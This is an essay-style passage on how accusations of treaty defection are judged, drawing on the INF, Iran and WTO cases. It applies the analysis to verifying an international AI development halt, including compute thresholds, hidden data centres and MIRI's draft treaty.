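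The main difficulty is identifying what happened. A small nuclear blast, a chemical explosion of the same force and a minor earthquake can produce seismic signals too faint to tell apart. Radioactive gas would be much better evidence, but a small explosion deep underground may release very little of it, and the most useful gases decay within weeks. The United States made its accusation more than five years after the event.

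A state can make the signal fainter still by a method called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant sensors. In a decoupled test, as NNSA (2026) explains, the device explodes inside a large underground chamber, so much less of the shock reaches the sensors. If a chamber reduced the signal to a twentieth (an invented figure), a 400-tonne explosion would look like a 20-tonne one. The possibility of decoupling also makes an accusation hard to disprove, because the accuser can attribute a weak signal to it.

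Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but "a singular explosion", and that it matched neither an earthquake nor mining, as quoted by RBC-Ukraine. But the CTBTO recorded two events, and the coordinates that Floyd published put them roughly 60 km apart. Such estimates are rough for events this small, and one of the two could have been an explosion and the other something else, but Yeaw's description does not account for both. Even if he is right that there was an explosion, the seismic data would not show that it was nuclear. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies found no conclusive evidence for or against the claim in satellite pictures, according to International Business Times UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. The government may have secret intelligence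 that would settle the matter, but on the public evidence the accusation is possible but unproven.

The CTBT would let member states send inspectors to the site at short notice, but it is not yet in force. It takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States and China. By not ratifying the treaty, the United States has helped prevent inspections that could have tested its own claim.

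By October 2026 the United States had still not carried out an explosive nuclear test. On 30 September the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. It said the United States had "determined" that China conducted a test in 2020, but Daryl Kimball said nine days later, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. He urged the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites without waiting for the treaty. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was already pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. Visits that included Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, could help prevent a similar dispute in future, but they would come too late to find most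 of the evidence from June 2020.

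## Who should decide: possible judges and their errors

The American charge that China tested a nuclear weapon in 2020 remains unresolved partly because the United States has an interest in the answer and nobody else has the authority to settle it. Anyone who judges such a charge can make two kinds of error. A *false declaration* is a finding of defection when none has happened, by mistake or on purpose. A *missed defection* is a real one that nobody finds in time. Demanding more evidence reduces false declarations but increases missed defections, so it helps to decide how much evidence is enough before comparing the possible judges.

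### What one alarm is worth

The figures in this example are invented. A state has a 5 per cent chance of defecting in any year. Its rival's monitors raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time when it defects and 5 per cent of the time when it does not.

Over a thousand such years, the state defects in 50, and the monitors catch 40 of those defections. They also raise an average of 47.5 false alarms in the 950 quiet years. Only 40 of the 87.5 alarms are real, so a single alarm means that defection is about 46 per cent likely. The monitors are wrong in only one quiet year out of twenty, but quiet years are so much more common than defections that even this small error rate produces many false alarms.

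A declaration could instead require a second alarm from an equally good, independent source. Both sources would catch the defection in 32 of the 50 bad years, and both would raise a false alarm in only about 2.4 of the quiet years. Two alarms would therefore make defection about 93 per cent likely, but detection would fall from 80 per cent to 64 per cent.

### How sure a judge should be

Let F be the cost of a false declaration, M the cost of a missed defection, and p the probability that the state has defected. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. A judge should declare when silence costs more, which is when

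p > F / (F + M).

If a false declaration does three times as much harm as a missed defection (F = 3, M = 1), the threshold for declaring is a 75 per cent probability of defection. One alarm leaves the probability well below that, and two alarms raise it above. A state that declared after any one alarm would do worse than one that ignored its monitors. Over a thousand years, its errors would do about 152 units of harm, compared with 50 if it never declared and 25 if it waited for two alarms.

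An accuser that gains from being released has a lower F, because a false declaration at least frees it to do something it wanted to do. If its F is 0.5 and M is 1, its threshold is 33 per cent, and one alarm is enough. Even if it reads the evidence correctly and reports it truthfully, it declares too soon because other states bear much of the harm from a mistake. If it would welcome any excuse to leave, its F is zero or less and it needs no evidence.

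Governments friendly to the accused have the opposite bias. One that cares little about a missed defection, with F = 3 and M = 0.1, would want to be 97 per cent sure of a defection before declaring it, so even two alarms would not be enough.

Nobody can measure F and M for a real treaty, so the formula can't be used to set a legal standard of proof. But it shows why honest governments can disagree about the same evidence, and why better evidence helps. If the second source raises no alarm, the probability of defection drops to about 15 per cent, and neither the eager accuser nor the careful judge declares a defection. If it raises an alarm, both do. They disagree only when the evidence is middling, which is common.

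### The accuser alone: the INF treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. After the treaty's inspections ended in 2001, the two sides had only the Special Verification Commission, a forum where they could "theoretically" resolve questions about compliance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The commission had no way to settle a dispute if one side alleged a violation and the other denied it.

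American officials had concerns about a Russian cruise missile as early as 2008 and formally found Russia in violation in July 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They gave no evidence then and did not publish the missile's name, 9M729, until late 2017. A year later Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the programme. It first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for a weapon intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

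Russia said that the missile's longest flight from its test site had covered less than 480 km. In January 2019 it offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that its MK-41 launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. American officials refused, arguing that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew, and insisted that Russia destroy it. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia made accusations too, including Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov's claim that American drone tests had broken the treaty since 1999, but nobody had the power to rule on either side's charges.

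*United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, sets out the legal grounds that let the United States act without a ruling. The treaty allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if "it decides" that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The general law of treaties also allows one party to a bilateral treaty to suspend it if the other commits a material breach. The United States used both grounds on 2 February 2019, suspending the treaty and giving notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended the treaty the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

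The process was slow even without a judge. More than four years passed between the American finding and the suspension, and the White House counted more than 30 meetings with Russia over nearly six years of diplomacy. An accuser that acts alone can move as fast as it likes, but for much of that time the American government thought the treaty was still worth saving.

By 2018 the United States had another reason to leave the treaty. China had never joined and was building missiles that the treaty barred the United States from building. President Trump cited both China and the Russian violation when he announced the withdrawal. His defence secretary, James Mattis, had said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", although he also thought it could erode other arms control agreements. In the formula, the direct military part of M was modest, and the gain from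 release lowered F.

PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement* noted that suspension would let the United States test banned missiles before the six-month withdrawal period was over. The United States waited until 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, to fire a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 km. Officials had announced the plan in March, according to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout* (2019). Dahlgren's *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (2019) records that the launcher was an MK-41. Russia had complained about this type of launcher.

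Later evidence nevertheless supports the accusation. Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and a military source said that one flew more than 1,200 km, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ukraine is not neutral, but Reuters also examined pictures of debris marked 9M729, and the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis found the parts consistent with that missile. A flight in 2025 does not strictly prove what the missile could do in 2019, but it makes Russia's claimed range of 480 km very hard to believe.

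So the United States was probably right about the breach and also had something to gain by declaring it. Europeans bore some of the consequences. NATO allies fully supported the withdrawal in public, but many had reportedly been dismayed when Trump first announced it. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called the collapse "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations, yet complained that Washington and Moscow had cancelled a treaty "essentially designed for Europe". Suspending the treaty also freed Russia, the accused party, to deploy the 9M729 and develop other banned missiles "without constraint", as the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits* pointed out.

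Congress had considered enacting something very close to a suspension clause for this treaty. A House bill for 2018 provided that the treaty's ban would stop binding the United States under American law once the president determined that Russia had flight-tested, produced or still possessed a prohibited missile. In the final act, Congress dropped that provision and told the director of national intelligence to report Russian violations to it. The next year it asked the president to determine whether Russia was in material breach. In each version, the judge was an official of the accusing government.

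### One accuser or six

A reversed vote lets other states stop an accuser that has no veto, if they can win the vote. When the accuser has a veto, as in the Iran case, the vote adds little more than a delay and some publicity.

The risk of a false notice also grows with the number of states that can give one. In 2015 six states besides Iran could do so. Suppose that each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a quiet year, that their errors were independent, and that each would give notice on its own alarm. The chance that none of them erred would be 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74 per cent, which leaves about a 26 per cent chance of at least one false notice in any quiet year.

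Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that if several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is optimal. They propose a principle of conformity to discourage agents from acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the problem does not affect every kind of agent, because rational ones would allow for it. The objection works well in the example. A state that knew it was the only one of six to see an alarm should conclude that it had almost certainly made a mistake, since a real defection would have set off most of the other alarms. But governments often keep their intelligence secret, so a state may not be able to tell from its partners' silence whether they saw an alarm.

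The assumption of independence is doubtful. Allies share intelligence, look at the same satellite pictures and read the same inspectors' reports. One event, such as a small earthquake near a test site, could mislead all of them. They also consult each other before acting, as the three European governments did in 2025. If all six always made the same mistakes, the yearly chance of a false notice would be 5 per cent, so the real figure is probably between 5 and 26 per cent.

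The same doubt makes corroboration less valuable. If the second source only repeats the first, its alarm adds no evidence, and the probability of defection stays at 46 per cent. If the second source instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms and catches 80 per cent of defections, two alarms raise the probability to only about 57 per cent, which is below the 75 per cent threshold. Anyone relying on agreement among several governments should therefore ask where each of them got its information.

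### A majority of the parties

In theory, a majority of independent judges does better than any one of them. The table continues the example of six states and assumes their errors are independent.

| Rule for declaring a defection | Chance of declaring a real defection | Chance of a false declaration in a quiet year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One named state sees an alarm | 80 per cent | 5 per cent |
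| Any one of the six sees an alarm | Over 99.9 per cent | 26 per cent |
| At least four of the six see an alarm | 90 per cent | Under 0.01 per cent |

A four-vote rule catches more defections than a single state would and almost never finds a compliant state guilty. These results depend on governments voting on what they have seen, and there is little sign that they do. The Security Council's splits in 2020 and 2025 were not over different measurements of Iran's programme. Governments vote as allies, trading partners and rivals, so how the majority votes depends mostly on which states joined the agreement.

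A majority of a treaty's parties can decide within days whether one of them has defected. Any group large enough to prevent a majority can block the decision, and in a two-party treaty the accused can always do so alone.

### A technical body

Technical experts can report what they found and leave the verdict to others, as the IAEA's inspectors did before the European notice. This works for a question such as how far a missile flew, but much less well for whether a breach is "significant", because that depends on what the parties wanted from the bargain.

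*Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park 2009) gives a reason to want an outside body even if it knows no more than the accuser. In Park's model, two countries can each hide trade barriers, and each gets only a private, unreliable signal of what the other is doing. If a country punishes based on its own signal, its partner cannot check that signal. The punishments must therefore be designed so that neither country gains by inventing a violation or overlooking one, which limits how long they can last. An impartial third party that announces its judgement gives both countries the same public signal, so they can agree on a punishment of any length.

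Park finds that the third party probably helps most when its signals are fairly accurate, because the countries can then use the smallest punishment and aim it only at the accused. But if punishments would be triggered too often, the best arrangement in the model relies on the threat of a permanent tariff war. Park also assumes that the third party is impartial, which governments constantly dispute.

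The governments that appoint and fund a technical body can obstruct it, and the accused can shut it out. It works quickly if its inspectors are already in place, but otherwise it may take months or years to start. If inspectors had still been working under the INF treaty and had been allowed to watch flight tests, they might have settled how far the 9M729 missile flew. They would still have had to work out that a long flight and a short one, each legal on its own, were tests of the same forbidden weapon.

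### A court or arbitrators: the WTO

Under Article 23 of the dispute rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), members have agreed not to decide for themselves that another member has violated a trade agreement. They must use the dispute procedure to establish a violation, and they need permission before they retaliate.

A panel first hears the complaint and reports, normally within six months. The loser can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven people, three of whom hear each case, usually within 60 days. The members then adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the state that won, agree to reject it. The Security Council's vote on Iran was also reversed in this way, but it protected the accuser's belief rather than an outside judge's finding.

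A state that loses gets a reasonable period to change its conduct, which as a guideline should not exceed 15 months. If it does nothing, the winner may ask to suspend some of the trade concessions it granted, in an amount "equivalent" to the harm. If they disagree about the amount, arbitrators set it, and the winner cannot retaliate until the arbitrators finish. Retaliation must stop once the loser removes the offending measure. The Iran deal had no comparable limit.

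Even when everyone keeps to the timetable, the procedure can take about 29 months: about 12 from the creation of a panel to a final ruling after an appeal, up to 15 to comply, and 2 for arbitration. Retaliation is available only against a state that fails to comply in time, so a state can break a rule for two years and avoid retaliation by stopping at the deadline. That may be tolerable for a tariff, but it is a serious defect if the violator gains something lasting in those two years, such as a new weapon or the knowledge of how to build one.

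The rules also let a panel appoint a group of experts to report on a scientific question. Officials of the governments in dispute cannot serve in the group, and citizens of those countries can normally serve only if both sides agree. The group advises and the panel decides, so the people who report on the facts are not the ones who rule on the dispute.

### How the WTO lost its appeal body

The Appellate Body no longer functions, because the United States has refused to let members fill its vacancies. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the United States blocked the appointments for the 102nd time, despite a proposal from 132 members. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* called this a six-year blockade. The United States complains that the body created rights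 and obligations that were not in the agreements, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

Under the dispute rules, members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. With nobody to hear appeals, a losing state can block adoption indefinitely by filing one. Some members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead, but that does not help in a dispute with a state that has not joined the agreement.

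The governments that designed the system made the same omission as the negotiators of Resolution 2231. They prevented a single state from blocking a ruling, but not from blocking the appointment of the judges. Although 132 members blame Washington for this, the American complaint points to a real weakness of courts. Judges have to interpret vague rules, and a powerful state that dislikes the interpretation may decide that it never agreed to be bound by it.

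At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to examine American duties of 25 per cent and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The United States had imposed them after conducting two investigations under Section 301 of its 1974 Trade Act. Brazil argues that the duties violate both the dispute rules and the trade agreement. The United States objected to the panel and replied that the investigations addressed Brazilian policies that harm it. No panel has ruled on the claim, but the United States, which had once agreed to let others judge, was again relying on its own findings.

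### The deciders compared

| Decider | Who can block a declaration | Speed | What it does badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The accuser alone | Nobody | As fast as the accuser wants | Declares too soon if it gains from being released |
| The accuser, subject to a reversed vote | Enough states to pass a resolution, unless the accuser can veto it | 30 days in the Iran case | Hardly restrains an accuser with a veto |
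| A majority of the parties | Any group that can deny it the votes | Days, or never | Votes by alliance, and cannot break a tie between two parties |
| A technical body | The accused, by refusing access, and the governments that control appointments or funds | Quick if inspectors are in place | Cannot settle how serious a breach is |
| A court or arbitrators | A state that can stop appointments, or a loser that appeals to an empty bench | About 29 months at the WTO | Too slow for a violation with lasting gains |

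The deciders with the most to lose from a false declaration tend to be the slowest or the easiest to block. The accuser is the only decider nobody can block, but its F is the most likely to be too low. Dividing the work looks more promising than searching for one good judge. Inspectors can report what happened while somebody else decides what it justifies. One group can also rule on the breach and another on the size of the response, as at the WTO.

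### Why a temporary response can be enough

Any of these judges will sometimes be wrong, so it also matters how long a declaration lasts. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep prices high. Each firm would like to sell more than its share. The others cannot see its output, only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak.

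In Green and Porter's model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume their restraint. Cheating makes a price war more likely, so a firm does not cheat if the expected loss outweighs the extra profit. Price wars still break out although nobody has cheated, because weak demand can also push the price below the trigger. The firms know this but still start price wars, because if they forgave every low price, each would have a reason to cheat.

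The value of the arrangement to one firm is

V = d / (1 − b) + (c − d) / (1 − b + (b − b^T) × q).

Here c is the firm's profit per period under restraint and d is its profit per period during a price war. The firm gives next period's profit a weight of b relative to this period's. Weak demand sets off a price war with probability q, and restraint resumes T periods after the price drop.

To apply the formula to the two rival states, again with invented figures, suppose restraint is worth 1 unit a year to each and a breakdown is worth 0, b is 0.95, and q is the 5 per cent false alarm rate from before. Restraint would be worth 20 units if it never broke down, and 18.3 if each alarm suspended it for two years. If the first alarm ended it for good, it would be worth only 10.3, because a false alarm would eventually come.

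The permanent penalty deters more. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 80 per cent. The added risk of a two-year suspension outweighs a one-off gain from cheating of up to about 1.3 units, while the added risk of a permanent one outweighs a gain of up to about 7.3. The best length is therefore the shortest one that makes cheating unprofitable. If cheating brings a large and lasting advantage, a short suspension will not be enough.

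The model assumes that conditions stay the same over time, that everybody sees the same signal, and that the firms cannot single out one cheat for punishment. The authors call these assumptions "quite restrictive", but they thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted the model well. Estimates for that industry imply a price war about once a year, lasting about ten weeks. States fit the model less well because their intelligence is mostly private, the problem that Park's third party is meant to solve. A government would also struggle to explain suspending a treaty over an alarm it believed to be false.

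The most demanding assumption is that restraint resumes on schedule. The firms can return to their old output the next week, but Iran could not unlearn what it had learned from its advanced centrifuges, and the United States and Russia did not return to the INF treaty once each had begun planning new missiles. Of the arrangements discussed so far, only the WTO's rules require the response to end when the violation does.

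## How a state's return to AI development could be established

In July 2019 inspectors could tell that Iran was about 1 per cent over its uranium limit because they could weigh and sample the material. The uranium also stayed in place, so a second team could have checked the first team's findings. AI development leaves much less to measure. A trained model is a file that somebody can copy or move in secret, and a chip that helped to train a banned model last month looks the same as one that did not.

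*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that specialised AI chips are the easiest of a developer's inputs to keep account of. The chips have few other uses and fill large buildings, while data and algorithms take up almost no space. The chips resemble Iran's centrifuges more than its uranium, because inspectors can count them but have to watch them at work to know what they are producing.

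### Five facts that could lift a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the process that creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10^23. The 10^24 limit is about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft describes as close to the state of the art in August 2025.

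A training run above such a limit is the trigger most closely tied to the danger. Inspectors inside a declared data centre could probably detect one, but an outside observer can see only that the building uses power. The operator might be using that power to answer users' questions with an old model, which the draft allows. Even people with inside access could disagree about a borderline case, because the total depends on how they count operations and whether they treat two consecutive runs as one. An operator could also cheat by declaring permitted work and running something else.

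A second possible trigger is the discovery of undeclared chips. The draft requires states to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An undeclared data centre is the closest equivalent to a stock of uranium, because it stays in place and inspectors can visit it. A cheating state could disguise it as a cryptocurrency mine or scatter the chips in groups below the threshold. But a state could also have undeclared chips for innocent reasons. The draft treats broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, so a warehouse of scrap could be a violation. If the law treated every gap in the register as a return to AI development, a paperwork error could end the halt.

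Banned research is much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations used in two prominent models took less computing power than eight H100s to develop, an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable. A single project could also combine permitted and restricted research, since the draft permits research on medical diagnosis but restricts research on better methods for training general systems. An informant hoping for a reward might also invent a violation. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If that is right, some banned research would continue, and a clause that any banned research abroad could trigger could be invoked as soon as it took effect.

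The release of a more capable model is public, and anyone with access can test the model. But a release comes only after the model has been developed, and a secret project need not release anything. A release also doesn't show when or how the laboratory made the improvement. The laboratory may have trained the model before the halt, or found a better way to prompt an old one, which the draft does not forbid. A company could also exaggerate its results to impress investors. Scher concludes that measured performance can only show a need for further investigation.

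The other state's repeal of its halt law would usually be the easiest fact to prove, just as nobody disputed that the United States had withdrawn from the Iran deal. But mistakes are possible. A newspaper once thought the 1992 limit on nuclear tests had ended when it had only been moved. A government could also secretly tell officials not to enforce a law that was still on the books. Even after openly repealing its law, a state might not start training AI for months.

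Repeal of the law halting AI development and a large undeclared data centre look like the best triggers, because each leaves evidence that outsiders can check later. A clause limited to those two would produce few false declarations, but it would miss many violations, including a disguised training run in a declared data centre.

### What the evidence can show

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how much harder hidden facilities are to detect as they get smaller. The table combines their figures with an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. The last column scales up that estimate, ignoring the time that large clusters spend on coordination.

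| Size in H100s | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

A site just big enough for satellites to find reliably could finish a banned training run in little more than a day. A higher limit on training computation would give monitors more time. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only training runs above 10^27 operations, and a run of that size would take the same site more than three years. But a higher limit also permits more capable models, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor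 of three each year.

Taking satellite pictures does not require the accused state's permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten report, software searching such pictures for data centres found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis. The threshold also depends on nobody trying to hide the building. If a state did try, they would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

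A picture of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are doing. Electricity records have the same weakness, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. A covert site might not appear in those records, because it could generate its own power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

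Sales records help limit how many chips a state could hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, there would be enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors and only three firms make the memory they need.

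Inspections work best at sites a state has already declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that records a timed digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that the declared work matches those fingerprints. The method does not detect undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues also studied sensors attached to chips and security features built into them, and expect that a determined state could get around both until researchers make substantial progress.

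For now, detecting a secret return to AI development depends heavily on people who know about it and might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and any large secret project would also need builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. A government could still restrict the work to a small group that it watches closely, and as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know about it. Rewards for whistleblowers can encourage false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after someone independently confirms the allegation.

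Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the accused state's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But other governments find secret intelligence hard to check, as the American accusation about a Chinese nuclear test showed. A whistleblower would usually be a more independent second source than another government looking at the same satellite pictures.

Most of this research covers only detection. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave open what should trigger a response and how states should settle disputes. The MIRI draft proposes answers to both questions.

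### Two versions of one complaint procedure

The draft exists in two versions with different judges. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits and complaint deadlines as the version in the November report, but a much larger council.

| | November 2025 report | Book's website |
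| --- | --- | --- |
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Decisions | By consensus, so either can block | Mostly by majority, with no vetoes |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Both members must agree | A majority must agree |
| Training runs that need approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site approve in writing | 30 days without a reply counts as approval |
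| Details of declared runs | Shared with the United States and China | Kept confidential unless the agency finds a violation |

In both versions, a party that suspects another sends its complaint to that state, the council and the head of the technical body. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't resolve the complaint, the complaining state can ask the council to step in and request an inspection. Once the council calls for an inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to grant access, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. The council can call for at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country.

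The council can then find that a state has violated the agreement. It may require more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Neither version sets a standard of proof or a deadline for the council's decision.

If the accused state takes its full five days and the council acts at once, inspectors could arrive on the sixth day. The Iran procedure takes 35 days. Six days is fast enough for a training run that takes months but too slow for one that takes 28 hours, because the operator could send the finished model elsewhere over a network before inspectors arrived. They would still find the undeclared chips, which is another reason to prefer undeclared chips as a trigger.

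Under the report's rules, the procedure would probably fail in the most important case, an accusation between the United States and China, because the accused country could block both the inspection and the finding. Scher and colleagues chose the small council because these two countries lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. They also expect each country to run its own verification, and they would give each one all the technical body's information. That would help both governments reach a conclusion, but it gives them no way to settle a disagreement.

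The website's council avoids this problem but has a smaller one, because ten members must be present for a vote and six could prevent any decision by staying away. A great power may also refuse to join a body that can outvote it. Even without a veto, the right to demand an inspection may be hard to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the accused state cannot refuse, but according to Scher, none has ever done so.

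### Acting on "credible evidence"

Both versions allow a party to take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is breaking the limits in pursuit of superintelligence, or "imminently intends to". These actions can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

The draft does require an action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the acting state must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. It must also publish its targets and the conditions for stopping. The action ends when the technical body certifies that the activity has stopped, when the accused verifiably gives up or destroys the chips,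 or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and can penalise a state that acted without good reason.

This recreates much of the problem with the Iran deal. "Credible evidence" is a stricter test than the belief that Resolution 2231 required, but the accuser is still the first to apply it. As in the Iran deal, nobody has to certify that a threat existed, although the technical body can certify that it is over. The accuser also has to show only that somebody exceeded a limit, because under the definitions, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence.

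A mistake would also be harder to correct than it was with Iran. Governments can lift sanctions, but they cannot easily replace a destroyed data centre, and the attack might also destroy the evidence. Under the report's rules, the later review might reach no finding, because the United States or China could block one against itself. On the website's council, however, a majority could condemn either country.

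Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They argue that written conditions can at least limit abuse, and they hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. This answer is reasonable for a government that sincerely fears extinction, but less reassuring about one that wants to cripple a rival's AI industry and could use ambiguous satellite images as a pretext.

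The draft removes one temptation that a suspension clause creates, because accusing another state does not release the accuser from its own limits. A state that caught its rival cheating could bomb the rival's data centres but could not lawfully restart its own training. A state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, the same test as in the INF treaty, but it must give 12 months' notice, twice as long as that treaty required. During that year it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, and after leaving it remains open to attack if it seems to be pursuing superintelligence.

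A country that joined such an agreement could not also keep a national law that lifted its halt on AI development as soon as a rival defected. A frightened government would probably not obey the withdrawal rules, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, the rules give a government that mainly wants to resume its own work less reason to accuse a rival of defecting.

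### Private laboratories, accidents and outsiders

Suppose inspectors prove that a banned run took place in country B, but a private laboratory carried it out in violation of B's law. In the draft, each party promises "to not permit" such runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. This could mean that B is in breach whenever a company carries one out, or only if B's government knew or should have known. The draft does not specify which, but another of its rules suggests a workable test, because it requires a government that discovers an illegal run to report it to the technical body and halt it. If B does so promptly, it is still enforcing the ban, and it would be strange to treat the run as B's return to AI development.

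That test would not catch every government that hides behind a company. B could encourage a friendly laboratory and claim ignorance until somebody complained. Investigators would then have to find out who supplied the chips, the electricity and the money. Whether B's government was involved matters less for protective actions, which may target any "other actor", than for a suspension clause, which would release all of country A's laboratories because one of B's had broken the law. Some projects also cross borders, and Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Under their rules on research, all three states are responsible, and one of them could be the state making the accusation.

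A laboratory could exceed the limits by accident if it misclassified its work or underestimated the total number of operations. Classification matters because a run of 2 × 10^23 operations is allowed, with approval, if it creates a new model, but is twice the limit if it further trains an older one. The draft has no margin for error and no lesser category of violation for honest mistakes.

Where a training run takes place is probably better evidence of intent than how far it exceeds the limit. A small excess can be deliberate, as Iran's 1 per cent excess was. In a declared data centre, the operator has submitted its code and an estimate of the run's total computation beforehand, so there would be records to support a claim of accident. An operator with a large undeclared cluster has broken the rules before any training starts.

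A state that never joined the treaty has broken no promise, so its AI development is not a defection in the sense used for Iran. The draft treaty would still deny such states AI chips and the equipment to make them, and expose them to protective actions. But a treaty does not bind states outside it, so a non-member that was attacked would not be bound by the members' promise not to retaliate.

A suspension clause risks repeating what happened in 1998, when India's nuclear tests lifted an American ban that had little to do with India. 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, and could perform 10^24 operations in 12 days. Many countries have a company that could afford this. The halt might not last long if a run of this size by any foreign state or company could lift it.

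Ignoring outsiders would be risky too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States and China stopped developing AI and nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That would give the two governments time to cut off an outsider's chip supply or bring it into the agreement before they considered lifting their own halts.

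## Writing the suspension clause of an AI halt law

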